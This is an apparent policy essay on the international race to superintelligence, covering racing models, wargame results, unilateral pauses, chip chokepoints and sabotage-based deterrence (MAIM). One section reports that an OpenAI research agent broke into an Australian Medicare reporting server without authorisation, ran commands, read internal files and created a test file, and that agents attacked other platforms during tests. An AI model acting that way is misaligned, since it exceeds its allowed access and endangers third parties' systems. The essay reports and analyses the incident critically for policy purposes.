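This part of the argument is clever, but the step from having a reason to attack to actually attacking is a long one. Rendall and colleagues, who also warn of war, find it hard to imagine China or the United States fighting a nuclear-armed rival to prevent activity that looks harmless. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks may fail. On the other hand, the United States was willing to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and clear evidence of an intelligence explosion could alarm a rival at least as much. (Whether threats of sabotage could keep the peace is a separate question.)

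Rendall and colleagues also describe how a race could cause a war that nobody planned. AI capabilities are much harder to count than missiles, so each side may overestimate its own strength. A secret cyberattack could leave one side weaker than it knows. Faster weapons leave less time to think in a crisis, and a state falling behind might let AI make nuclear launch decisions. The Soviet "dead hand" system was a precedent for automating such decisions. Taiwan increases these risks because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already in dispute.

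### Can the leader spend its lead on safety?

Aschenbrenner agreed that alignment might be difficult and saw this as a reason to stay ahead. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He argued that the leader could slow down during an intelligence explosion, do extra work on alignment and still finish first, and could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

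Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already studied this trade-off in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). In their model, each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster, so if the winner chose s = 0.7, everyone faces a 30% risk of disaster.

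Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a safe victory by the other team at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a safe victory by its rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the follower has to make up the gap Δ by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its chance of a safe victory, and so the value of overtaking, is then about s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader wins and avoids disaster with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. The leader can add safety until the follower is indifferent between these two options:

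s − Δ = s(1 − e)

Subtracting s from both sides leaves Δ = se, so s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. Any more safety would tempt the follower to overtake.

With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, s rises to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60%. Once enmity is no greater than the lead, the leader can choose complete safety.

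A larger lead also reduces the risk, which gives advocates of speed some support. At complete enmity, doubling the lead to 0.4 cuts the risk from 80% to 60%. But if both teams speed up by the same amount, Δ and the risk stay the same. Racing can also make relations worse. Suppose a national sprint increases the lead from 0.2 to 0.25 but raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.75. The leader then chooses s = 0.33, and the risk of disaster rises from 60% to 67%.

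These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, so they are not forecasts. In the model, a team that takes no safety precautions is certain to cause a disaster, each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit, and one winner decides everyone's fate. The teams also cannot sign an agreement or stop. If alignment turned out to be easy, the risk would be lower in every case.

The risk also depends on how much capability a country must give up for safety. In a small extension of the model, if each unit of safety required giving up only half a unit of capability, the same lead would allow twice as much safety, and the risk at e = 1 would fall from 80% to 60%. This supports a proposal by Rendall and colleagues that countries share what they learn about alignment even with rivals, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear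 weapons.

The model assumes that a leader will take safety precautions when its lead allows. AI companies' record on this is mixed at best. In his contribution to the 2025 collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. He also reports that companies once held some models back for many months, but by 2025 typically gave outside testers between a few days and a few weeks. Better testing methods explain part of the change. Brundage thinks competition explains some of the rest, because companies were still releasing models with faults they knew about or could easily have found.

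Katzke and Futerman add that the leader's system would have to improve extremely fast to outclass every other military and every other advanced AI, which would leave little time to check whether control methods still worked. They conclude that the probability of losing control is high. But their argument shows only that the risk is higher than it would be with slower progress, and it could still be small. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly solved can therefore accept the argument and still favor racing. Few experts can claim that much confidence, though. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

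### Whose values would win?

Katzke and Futerman agree with those who favor racing that American dominance would be preferable to Chinese or Russian dominance, as long as the United States remained a liberal democracy. They doubt it would remain one because, as Kokotajlo also argued, superintelligence would give its controllers power over opponents at home. Those controllers might be a company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment, and they would find it much easier to carry out a coup.

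Elections and courts restrain a president partly because soldiers and officials can refuse unlawful orders. A superintelligence that simply obeyed its operators would remove that protection. Katzke and Futerman therefore think a superintelligence would have to follow constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, but they are not sure such a system is possible. Designing one would take public debate and political oversight, while a race calls for speed and secrecy.

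Someone who favors racing might reply that a risk of tyranny in America is still better than China extending one-party rule. That comparison is reasonable, but its strength depends on who would command the American system and what could stop them from misusing it. The US government has not published rules on this. Even a well-founded preference for democracy would not justify taking any risk of extinction to protect it.

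### What happened when people played out the race

Researchers have used role-playing games to study the race to superintelligence, because a real race can't be rerun to compare the results. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of the game *Intelligence Rising*, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually represented the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn, the teams allocated their research effort and took up to two policy actions, some of them secret, as they worked toward "radically transformative AI", meaning systems at roughly the level of AGI or beyond. At the end, a dice roll usually helped determine whether the AI was safe.

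In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Theft of AI secrets was among the most common events, so a team could lose its lead late in the game without seeing the danger. Often more than one team reached the most advanced AI on the final turn. Each then had to roll for safety, and the story ended badly if any of their systems was unsafe.

No team ever delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, even though the facilitator had explicitly offered the choice in almost all games and many of the players already knew and worried about AI risk. Of the results, this one bears most directly on whether a leading country would use its lead to improve safety. Some teams did pause development earlier, before reaching AGI, and this often prevented a catastrophe.

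Advocates of speed can also point out that in the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or develop the AI jointly, usually at least one team with substantial research resources cheated. The facilitators still concluded that good outcomes almost always required coordination, and that agreements needed rigorous verification. They also became more willing to accept China finishing first if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. They considered such guarantees critical for democracies and non-democracies alike, because a state that expects to survive has less reason to attack.

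The games can help show how a race could go wrong, but they are weak evidence about how often any of this would happen in reality. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged many of the players' actions and co-wrote the study. They filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 games and otherwise relied heavily on memory. The players came mostly from Europe and North America, so their portrayal of the Chinese government was largely a Western one. The game was partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, and its designers deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected it to be. A game also has a last turn, so players have less reason to wait than a real government would.

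### Could acceleration make the world more stable?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Brundage's chapter, makes a case for speed that does not depend on winning the race. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when states do not know what their rivals can do or intend to do. Getting through this period quickly would leave less time for mistakes. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

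Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival might interpret a blockade or what economic sanctions would lead to, and to warn leaders about consequences they had missed. If several countries used comparable simulations, they might at least agree on which actions were likely to cause a war.

Her argument requires moderate openness, with governments and competing companies able to see test results, the size of training runs or other signs of progress. She admits that a state which reveals its progress could lose out to one that hides it. A secret national project to reach superintelligence first would be the opposite of what she recommends. She also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so her proposal to speed up progress started from a much slower pace than many forecasters now expect.

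Brundage argues that speed is the problem because hurried developers cut corners and governments cannot adapt in time. Using a model of an AI race, Armstrong and his colleagues found that the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities, since a team that knows it is close behind has a stronger reason to cut back on safety. Openness about capabilities may reduce the risk of war, but it may also increase the risk of an unsafe system unless the countries agree on limits.

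A 2026 RAND report recommends a more cautious strategy, called "Freedom of Action", according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026). Under this strategy, the United States would spend money now to keep its options open. It would invest in AI safety, learn more about leading AI systems at home and abroad, modernise its security institutions, prepare emergency plans, and develop technology to verify agreements it might later want to sign.

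The report favours an American advantage but does not recommend an all-out race. In Clark's summary, acceleration is only one of seven possible strategies. The right choice depends on questions nobody can yet answer, such as how close the danger is, whether a decisive advantage is achievable and whether countries can restrain themselves together. A unilateral strategy may make sense if the United States can gain a decisive advantage and keep it. If the danger is close, buying time and building defences look better. Clark thinks current American policy mostly resembles acceleration, and compares it to improving a car's engine while spending nothing on brakes.

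Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also look for a course between winning the race and restricting it. They propose making the AI industry more resilient and developing defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. This preparation would appeal to a government that cannot tell which table describes its situation, because much of the work would be useful either way.

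Advocates of speed still have a good argument against their country stopping alone, because in both payoff tables a country does worst if it holds back while its rival races. Katzke and Futerman do not dispute this, but they argue for restraint by both sides. Until an agreement exists, a leading country may reasonably want to keep its general technological lead, and Katzke and Futerman note that it can do so without a project to build superintelligence. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, favours keeping the American lead through close relations with the laboratories and regulation that supports innovation. Such a lead could give a government something to bargain with. It could also provide time for safety work, if it is large enough and the government is willing to use it up.

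## Would strict regulation in one country be enough?

A country can license or ban large training runs before other countries agree to do the same, but a foreign laboratory may still build superintelligence. Restricted models and methods might also leak across the country's border, and an AI system developed abroad could cause harm inside the country however strictly it regulates its own developers.

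*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals published since 2023 and finds that researchers give similar reasons for preferring agreements to domestic rules: harms cross borders, competing states may neglect safety, and checking compliance would probably take international cooperation because the supply chain for AI chips is global. Researchers who propose treaties can be expected to favor them, however, so each of these reasons needs separate evidence.

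### How much time would an American pause buy?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group, wants an international halt to superintelligence research. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expect the next-closest developer to catch up in a couple of years.

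Neo Research's newer estimate is similar, putting DeepSeek's v4 Pro three to six months behind the Western frontier. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, this is also roughly the gap between the best closed models and what anyone can download. The gap may be smaller on particular tasks. For example, Kimi K2.7 could also produce the Fable 5 exploit.

These comparisons cover released models. American companies use some models internally before release, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so the true American lead may be longer than the lead measured from released models. Chinese companies may also be holding models back. A model can do well on familiar tests and worse on unfamiliar work, which would make a follower look closer than it is. An estimate of "several months" is probably about as precise as the evidence allows.

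AI can improve a lot in several months, judging by how much OpenAI's research agents improved between March and October, but safety research may need longer. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a few months would probably not be enough to solve alignment, and that even a decade probably wouldn't be if only humans did the research.

MIRI assumes that every leading American company stops and the Chinese ones continue at their usual pace. Its figure is the time until a Chinese company reaches the level at which the Americans stopped. That level could still be far from superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long the remaining work would take.

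### How models and methods cross borders

Open weights are the simplest case in which strict regulation in one country can fall short. A country can forbid its companies to train a certain kind of model, but if a foreign developer publishes the weights of one, people in that country can download them within hours. The government could outlaw possession, but to enforce the ban it would have to police the copying of files.

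The cost of reaching a given capability also falls quickly. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by around 400% a year, while computing keeps getting cheaper. He expects a capability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within roughly twelve months. A foreign developer that cannot afford to train a dangerous model this year may therefore be able to soon. A national limit set at a fixed amount of compute would also permit increasingly capable models, so the regulator would have to keep lowering it.

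Thieves can copy a closed model's weights, much as teams in *Intelligence Rising* stole each other's secrets. A competitor can also send the model a very large number of questions and train its own system to produce similar answers. This technique, called distillation, requires neither the weights nor the original training data. A company can close accounts that look suspicious, but if it cannot reliably check its users' nationality, as Anthropic could not in June, it will struggle to keep out a foreign rival that opens accounts under false names.

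Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much of their progress comes from copying. Kokotajlo thinks it largely builds on American progress. The companies could be using copied answers, published papers or the knowledge that a method works, which saves them from trying methods that don't.

### How an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare portal

In June 2026, Australia experienced a small case of the third problem, harm from a system built elsewhere. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending and was running it internally without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament in November.

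The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about four and five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Services Australia, a government agency, runs this website, which has aggregate figures about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

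OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, taken login details, deleted anything or set up lasting access. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) also reports that the agent did not reach individuals' medical records, though it describes the portal as containing private information. The Guardian reported that in June the agent also accessed three other systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

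OpenAI began searching its records of billions of training and evaluation runs after its agents attacked several outside platforms during tests in July. By 12 August, its security team had documented the Medicare breach. The company waited until 10 September to email Services Australia about it, using an address the agency keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff found the email about 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the incident until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

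By these dates, about 92 days passed between the breach and the news reaching the prime minister's office. For about the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. For the next 29, it knew but did not tell the Australian government. The government then took another nine days to inform the prime minister's office.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 24 September. A few days later OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which admits that its models accessed government websites without authorisation and that the company should have responded better. Albanese called the direct effects minor but considered the incident serious because a similar one elsewhere could do more damage. That assessment seems fair. The agent was looking for health statistics and appears to have done little harm, but it was an unreleased system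 in a foreign company's internal tests, so Australian rules on which AI products may be sold would not have applied to it.

### What could Australian law have done?

Australian law already makes it an offence to access or modify restricted data without authorisation. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), could not say whether anyone had committed an offence, but said a prosecution would be very difficult because an AI agent has no legal personality and so cannot hold intent or knowledge. Prosecutors would have to prove that the person or company that deployed the agent had the required intent or knowledge, even though the agent had acted in ways nobody directed or foresaw. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare incident, according to the Guardian report that Bot Mutiny cites.

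Australia also had no rule requiring AI companies to report such incidents. In September, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that such a rule was only a possibility for laws expected from 2027. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned, including one to consider mandatory reporting within a fixed time. It also announced an AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that break safety and security obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly.

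A reporting duty could have removed most of the 29 days in which OpenAI knew and said nothing. It would not have shortened the first 54 days unless the law also required the company to monitor its agents more closely. The government is considering an obligation to maintain security controls throughout development as well as deployment, which might require such monitoring.

The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply if a model engaged in harmful conduct and the company that developed it did not take reasonable steps to stop it. This would avoid much of Hattie's difficulty, because the case would depend on the company's precautions. A court would have to decide whether OpenAI's precautions in June were reasonable. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, called OpenAI's security "woeful" and noted that the company could simply have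 disconnected the agent's computer from the internet. When a journalist asked whether the incident would have broken the proposed laws, Albanese did not answer directly.

Enforcement is harder against a company based abroad. Walsh wants AI company leaders to be criminally liable because he thinks the companies are too rich to be deterred by fines. Australia has some leverage over OpenAI because the company has customers there, and its chief strategy officer apologised to a parliamentary inquiry. The planned laws may also tighten oversight of data centres, which would give the government another source of leverage. None of this would have much effect on a foreign military laboratory, or on a company that did no business in Australia.

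The most direct protection in this case was technical. If the Australian government had found the weakness in its own server first, it could have repaired it without anyone else's permission. A country can do a great deal of this work alone, although a superintelligence would presumably be better at finding the weaknesses that remained.

### Would slowing the leader slow everyone?

The obvious objection to a unilateral pause is that the country in second place would take the lead. Kokotajlo accepts that an agreement with China will eventually be needed, but by July he had come to think that the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match its rules. If Chinese companies largely build on American progress, an American slowdown will slow them too.

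This could change MIRI's six-month figure considerably. Suppose American laboratories stop when they are 18 months away from superintelligence, and a Chinese company takes six months to reach the same point. If the company then continues at the pace the Americans would have kept, it builds superintelligence 24 months after the pause began, a delay of six months. But once it passes the point where the Americans stopped, it has nobody to follow. If it then moves at half the American pace, the last stretch takes 36 months instead of 18, and the total delay is two years.

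| Chinese pace after catching up, compared with the American pace | Time from the pause to superintelligence | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|
| 120% | 21 months | 3 months |
| 100% | 24 months | 6 months |
| 75% | 30 months | 12 months |
| 50% | 42 months | 24 months |

The numbers are only illustrative. The top row could happen if American researchers moved abroad, or if Chinese companies used AI to speed up their own research more than expected. The lower rows are more plausible if Chinese companies remain short of chips. Nobody has good evidence for choosing between them, since no leading country has ever stopped. Kokotajlo's claim about Chinese dependence is also a judgement about the past, and a company only a few months behind may already be doing much original work.

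American regulation could restrict AI development without stopping it completely. One policy on Kokotajlo's list would cap the share of compute that companies use for research and development, for example at 20%, with the other 80% used to serve customers. This would leave less compute for an intelligence explosion while letting most of the business carry on. A company could try to disguise research as work for customers, so the government would need people who understood what the chips were doing.

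Another of his proposals might work badly if the United States adopted it alone. He wants AI companies to publish almost everything about how they train their models, partly so that safety researchers can find mistakes and partly so that other companies and countries can catch up. This may be sensible as part of a verified agreement, but without one it would help foreign developers close the gap during the pause.

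The payoff tables in the previous section also count against unilateral restraint, but they describe a one-time choice, and a government can reverse a domestic rule. A country with a six-month lead could pause development for two months, offer to extend the pause if China matched it, and resume if China refused. It would lose part of its lead, but it might learn whether China was willing to slow down, which is difficult to find out while both countries are going as fast as they can.

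### Can one country's rules reach abroad?

A large market's rules can affect how companies behave in other countries. If it is cheaper for a company to build one product for the whole world than a separate one for Europe, the company may follow European rules everywhere, which lawyers call the Brussels effect. This applies partly to AI. A company can switch off a chatbot feature for European users at little cost, but it is unlikely to train a second leading model just to satisfy the European Commission. European rules on training, testing and the security of model weights could therefore influence how a company handles the model it sells in America and Asia.

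The incentive lasts only as long as the company wants European customers. A laboratory that believed it was close to superintelligence might keep its best system for internal research, where the EU AI Act may not reach it. The Brussels effect is therefore likely to make commercial models safer in the years before superintelligence, but much less likely to stop a laboratory from building superintelligence itself.

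A few countries can also influence AI development abroad because they control chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Scher and colleagues point out that a developer needs thousands of specialised chips to train a leading model. The Netherlands, Taiwan and the United States could each slow a foreign programme by refusing to export chips or the machines that make them, even if that programme ignored their domestic laws.

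This kind of pressure acts slowly and may weaken with time. Scher and colleagues warn that delay makes it more likely that hardware will spread and supply-chain bottlenecks will ease, and a country cut off from foreign machines has a strong reason to develop its own. Refusing to export also does nothing to stop a superintelligence project in the exporting country or one of its allies. The Netherlands, for example, could obstruct China this way much more easily than it could obstruct the United States.

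### Should domestic governance come first?

Ball would start with institutions inside one country. He thinks international governance has shortcomings as a way to manage the transition to advanced AI, though he does not dismiss it, and he has similar doubts about compute limits, lawsuits and a central government regulator. In his proposal, the government authorises several competing private bodies to inspect AI developers, and it can oversee those bodies to guard against a race to the bottom. A company that volunteers for inspection and meets a heightened standard of care gets protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models.

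He also wants the rules to apply to companies as a whole. Individual models change almost every week, and the methods for making them change too, so a legal definition of a dangerous model can soon become outdated. Regulating the company could cover its internal models and research practices. Such a system would have covered the agent that broke into the Medicare portal if OpenAI had joined it.

Joining would be voluntary, and the least careful company has the least reason to invite inspectors. Protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse also gives companies little incentive to prevent accidents that involve no customer.

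The case for starting at home does not depend on the details of his scheme, however. A government that promises other countries to limit its laboratories needs technical staff and access to training records to know what the laboratories are doing, and the legal power to intervene. Without these, it cannot reliably keep its promise even when it wants to. Domestic regulation would put these in place and show which rules were unworkable before anyone wrote them into a treaty.

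Ball and MIRI disagree more fundamentally about what would count as success. Ball thinks absolute control over all AI development is impossible, and hopes for "a modicum of order" among the leading companies. Scher and colleagues think a halt must extend to all countries, because misaligned superintelligence from any of them could be irreversible. Orderly conduct by most of the leading companies may be a reasonable aim if society can survive and correct mistakes, but it is not enough if a single careless project could cause a global catastrophe. Someone unsure which of these is true could still support domestic rules now, as long as working on them does not become an excuse to postpone negotiations.

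### Which countries can change the outcome alone?

The United States has by far the most influence, because it hosts the leading laboratories and can order them to stop. On current evidence, such an order would delay the first superintelligence by several months if Chinese companies kept up the American pace, and perhaps by a year or two if they slowed down without a leader to follow. The delay would be shorter if the laboratories' model weights or researchers left the country.

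While American companies are ahead, China cannot do much to delay the first superintelligence by stopping its own companies. A Chinese pause would matter most if the United States were willing to pause too, because it would extend the delay from six months to a couple of years, by MIRI's estimates. The Netherlands and Taiwan can slow the growth of other countries' computing power over several years, as long as nobody else can make the same chipmaking machines and chips. The European Union can raise the standard of care at companies that want European customers, but it has little power over when superintelligence appears. The United Kingdom could hold up Google DeepMind's work in London, which might delay that company but would leave its American competitors free to continue.

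Australia and most other countries have no such power. They can repair their own systems, require companies with local customers to report incidents quickly, and prosecute companies that take no reasonable precautions. With faster reporting, the Australian government might have learned of the Medicare breach several weeks earlier.

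## Could threats between rivals replace an agreement?

A government that fears a foreign superintelligence project and has no treaty to invoke against it could threaten sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) turned this idea into a doctrine. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. Under this doctrine, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states expect rivals to sabotage any bid for unilateral AI dominance, so none dares to make one.

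### From espionage to missile strikes

Hendrycks and his co-authors think a state has reason to stop a rival's project whether it fears that the rival will dominate or that it will lose control of its AI. They also think sabotage is relatively easy because the leading projects depend on huge data centres. They therefore claim that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, even if no government has adopted it as policy.

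The threatening state would start with espionage. If it found a project it could not tolerate, it could move to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other government a chance to back down before the next. To keep this arrangement stable, the three authors want states to discuss which projects would provoke an attack, build data centres in remote places, and accept some inspection.

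"Superintelligence Strategy" combines MAIM with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and competitiveness means using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces. Countries would therefore keep developing AI, but without trying to get far ahead of everyone else.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that, under this strategy, security at the main AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep models from non-state groups, yet weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the projects. Meeting both requirements may become harder as AI makes small groups better at hacking.

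MAIM's appeal is that it can begin without a treaty or much trust, because intelligence agencies and military cyber units already exist. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that mutual deterrence is better than a race, partly because it slows both sides down.

### How does it compare with nuclear deterrence?

The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed itself. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAD had features MAIM lacks. The target of a missile launch can see the missiles coming and knows who sent them, and enough of its own weapons will survive to make retaliation almost certain. AI development, by contrast, is gradual, a state can partly hide it, and nobody knows how well an attack on it would work.

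Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that this comparison sets the wrong standard, because MAD depends on retaliation and MAIM depends on pre-emption. Under MAIM, a state does not need to survive a first strike or prove who carried one out. They are right about both features, but pre-emption makes warning harder because a state has to act on a forecast instead of responding to an attack that has already happened.

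In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses Cold War logic. In this account, nuclear peace held because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would make striking first the normal way to keep order.

### Which step would trigger an attack?

A threat of sabotage deters only if both governments can recognise the forbidden step and the threatening government can see its rival take it. The sabotage must also work in time, and a state that holds back needs some assurance that its rival will hold back too. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, who also worked on MIRI's proposal for an international halt, compared Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) with seven conditions for successful deterrence. He thought its main weakness was the lack of clear red lines that a rival could monitor.

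Hendrycks has proposed drawing a line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research without human involvement. But a company can approach this point in small steps, none of which looks like a reason to attack. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on some research tasks between March and October, but no particular success rate marks the start of a bid for dominance. Even with eleven weeks of access to Anthropic, METR could only estimate the acceleration there within a wide range. A foreign intelligence service would have to make a similar judgement with much less help.

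Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line can deter without being precise. American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, but rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. States could also clarify their red lines through talks, or by starting with mild sabotage.

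This is a fair answer to the demand for an exact threshold. However, two governments might disagree about whether anything unusual had happened in automated research, whereas everyone notices when a power grid fails, even if they disagree about how much damage justifies war.

### Could a rival see it in time?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025, and its developers credited their success partly to better algorithms. A state that counted only chips could miss a similar advance, or wrongly conclude that a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service was trying to build superintelligence.

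False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose there are 20 large AI projects, one of which is a real bid for dominance. An intelligence agency recognises a real bid 90% of the time and mistakes an ordinary project for a bid 5% of the time. It can expect 0.9 correct alarms and 0.95 false ones (5% of 19), so slightly more than half of its alarms would be false. These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever harmless projects greatly outnumber dangerous ones.

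Nuclear early-warning systems also produced false alarms. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missile launches that had not happened, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. Ground radar could check such a report within minutes, but an analyst assessing a foreign laboratory has no comparable independent check.

Rivals may also have little time to respond. Arnold worries that a breakthrough could take effect before anyone can act, and Abecassis notes that some people expect fully automated research to move too fast for rivals to identify it and react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years.

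Even several months might not be enough to climb the whole escalation ladder. If the dangerous period lasts six months, and analysts need two months to be confident and leaders take one to decide, three months remain for every step from covert sabotage upwards. During the pauses meant to let a rival back down, its researchers could finish their work. For comparison with the analysts' two months, OpenAI apparently took almost eight weeks to discover its own agent's Medicare breach.

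Inspections would help, and the original strategy proposes using the threat of sabotage to obtain them. Abecassis finds this circular, because the threat requires a red line that the threatening state can monitor, and it may need inspections to do that. Hendrycks and Khoja think espionage and imprecise threats would be enough to start with, and that states would then prefer openness to constant suspicion. A state under suspicion might instead hide its work better. Arnold points out that spying on a project can also turn into stealing from it, which would help the spying country's own programme.

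### Would sabotage stop the project?

Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise that AI development is vulnerable to attack. Leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that give off too much heat to be easily built underground, and protecting them would take money and time away from research. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) were much more doubtful. As Mazarr later summarised their argument, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

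People who disagree about how easily a country could disrupt a rival's AI development may be thinking of different targets. A single enormous training run could be fairly easy to disrupt, but a country's whole AI industry is much more spread out. An intelligence explosion might also depend less on one training run than on running many copies of a finished model as researchers, and those copies can work in several places.

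Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project without ending it, because developers can restore a version saved before the damage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. He has also seen tabletop exercises in which the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other. Both kept advancing, but more slowly, and he had yet to see even physical strikes halt development.

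AI projects may become harder to sabotage over time. If training efficiency triples every year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $4 million in five years, according to a comment on a later review of the debate. A project that small would be easier to hide. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects also became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on the threat of missile strikes and would be dangerously unstable.

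The RAND critics raised another problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that stops its project loses the project, and so does a state whose rival sabotages it, so the threat may give it little reason to stop. A simple formula shows when this objection holds. Let p be the chance that sabotage prevents a win, W the value of winning, C any further cost of being attacked, and R the value of a situation in which both sides hold back. A state should hold back if

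R > (1 − p)W − pC

If R and C are both zero, the state should race unless sabotage is certain to succeed, as the critics said. But if W is 10, p is 0.9 and C is still zero, racing is worth only 1, so a modest benefit from mutual restraint would deter the state. If p falls to 0.5, racing is worth 5. The threatening state then has to offer a better deal, which raises R, or threaten wider punishment, which raises C and makes war more likely.

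Hendrycks and Khoja argue that C would not be zero, because a state determined to race would have to pay for heavy defences and face growing hostility. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries, which implies that R is already high enough. If governments agreed, the threat would matter mainly as insurance against cheating.

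### Would the threatened country back down?

China may be reluctant to attack American data centres even if it fears American superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike would be more dangerous. Delaney writes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the MAIM debate, that China apparently cannot launch a long-range strike that the United States would know to be non-nuclear. Washington might have to decide how to respond before it knew whether the missile was carrying a nuclear warhead.

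Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear development. The comparison supports the claim that states sometimes attack a programme before it succeeds. It is weaker evidence about China and the United States, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Private companies complicate deterrence because a Chinese threat would have to persuade Washington, which would then have to restrain the laboratory. Abecassis thinks a government might let its companies continue for fear that any intervention would ruin the country's chance of winning. The June directive against Anthropic did not restrict internal training, which is what a rival would most want stopped.

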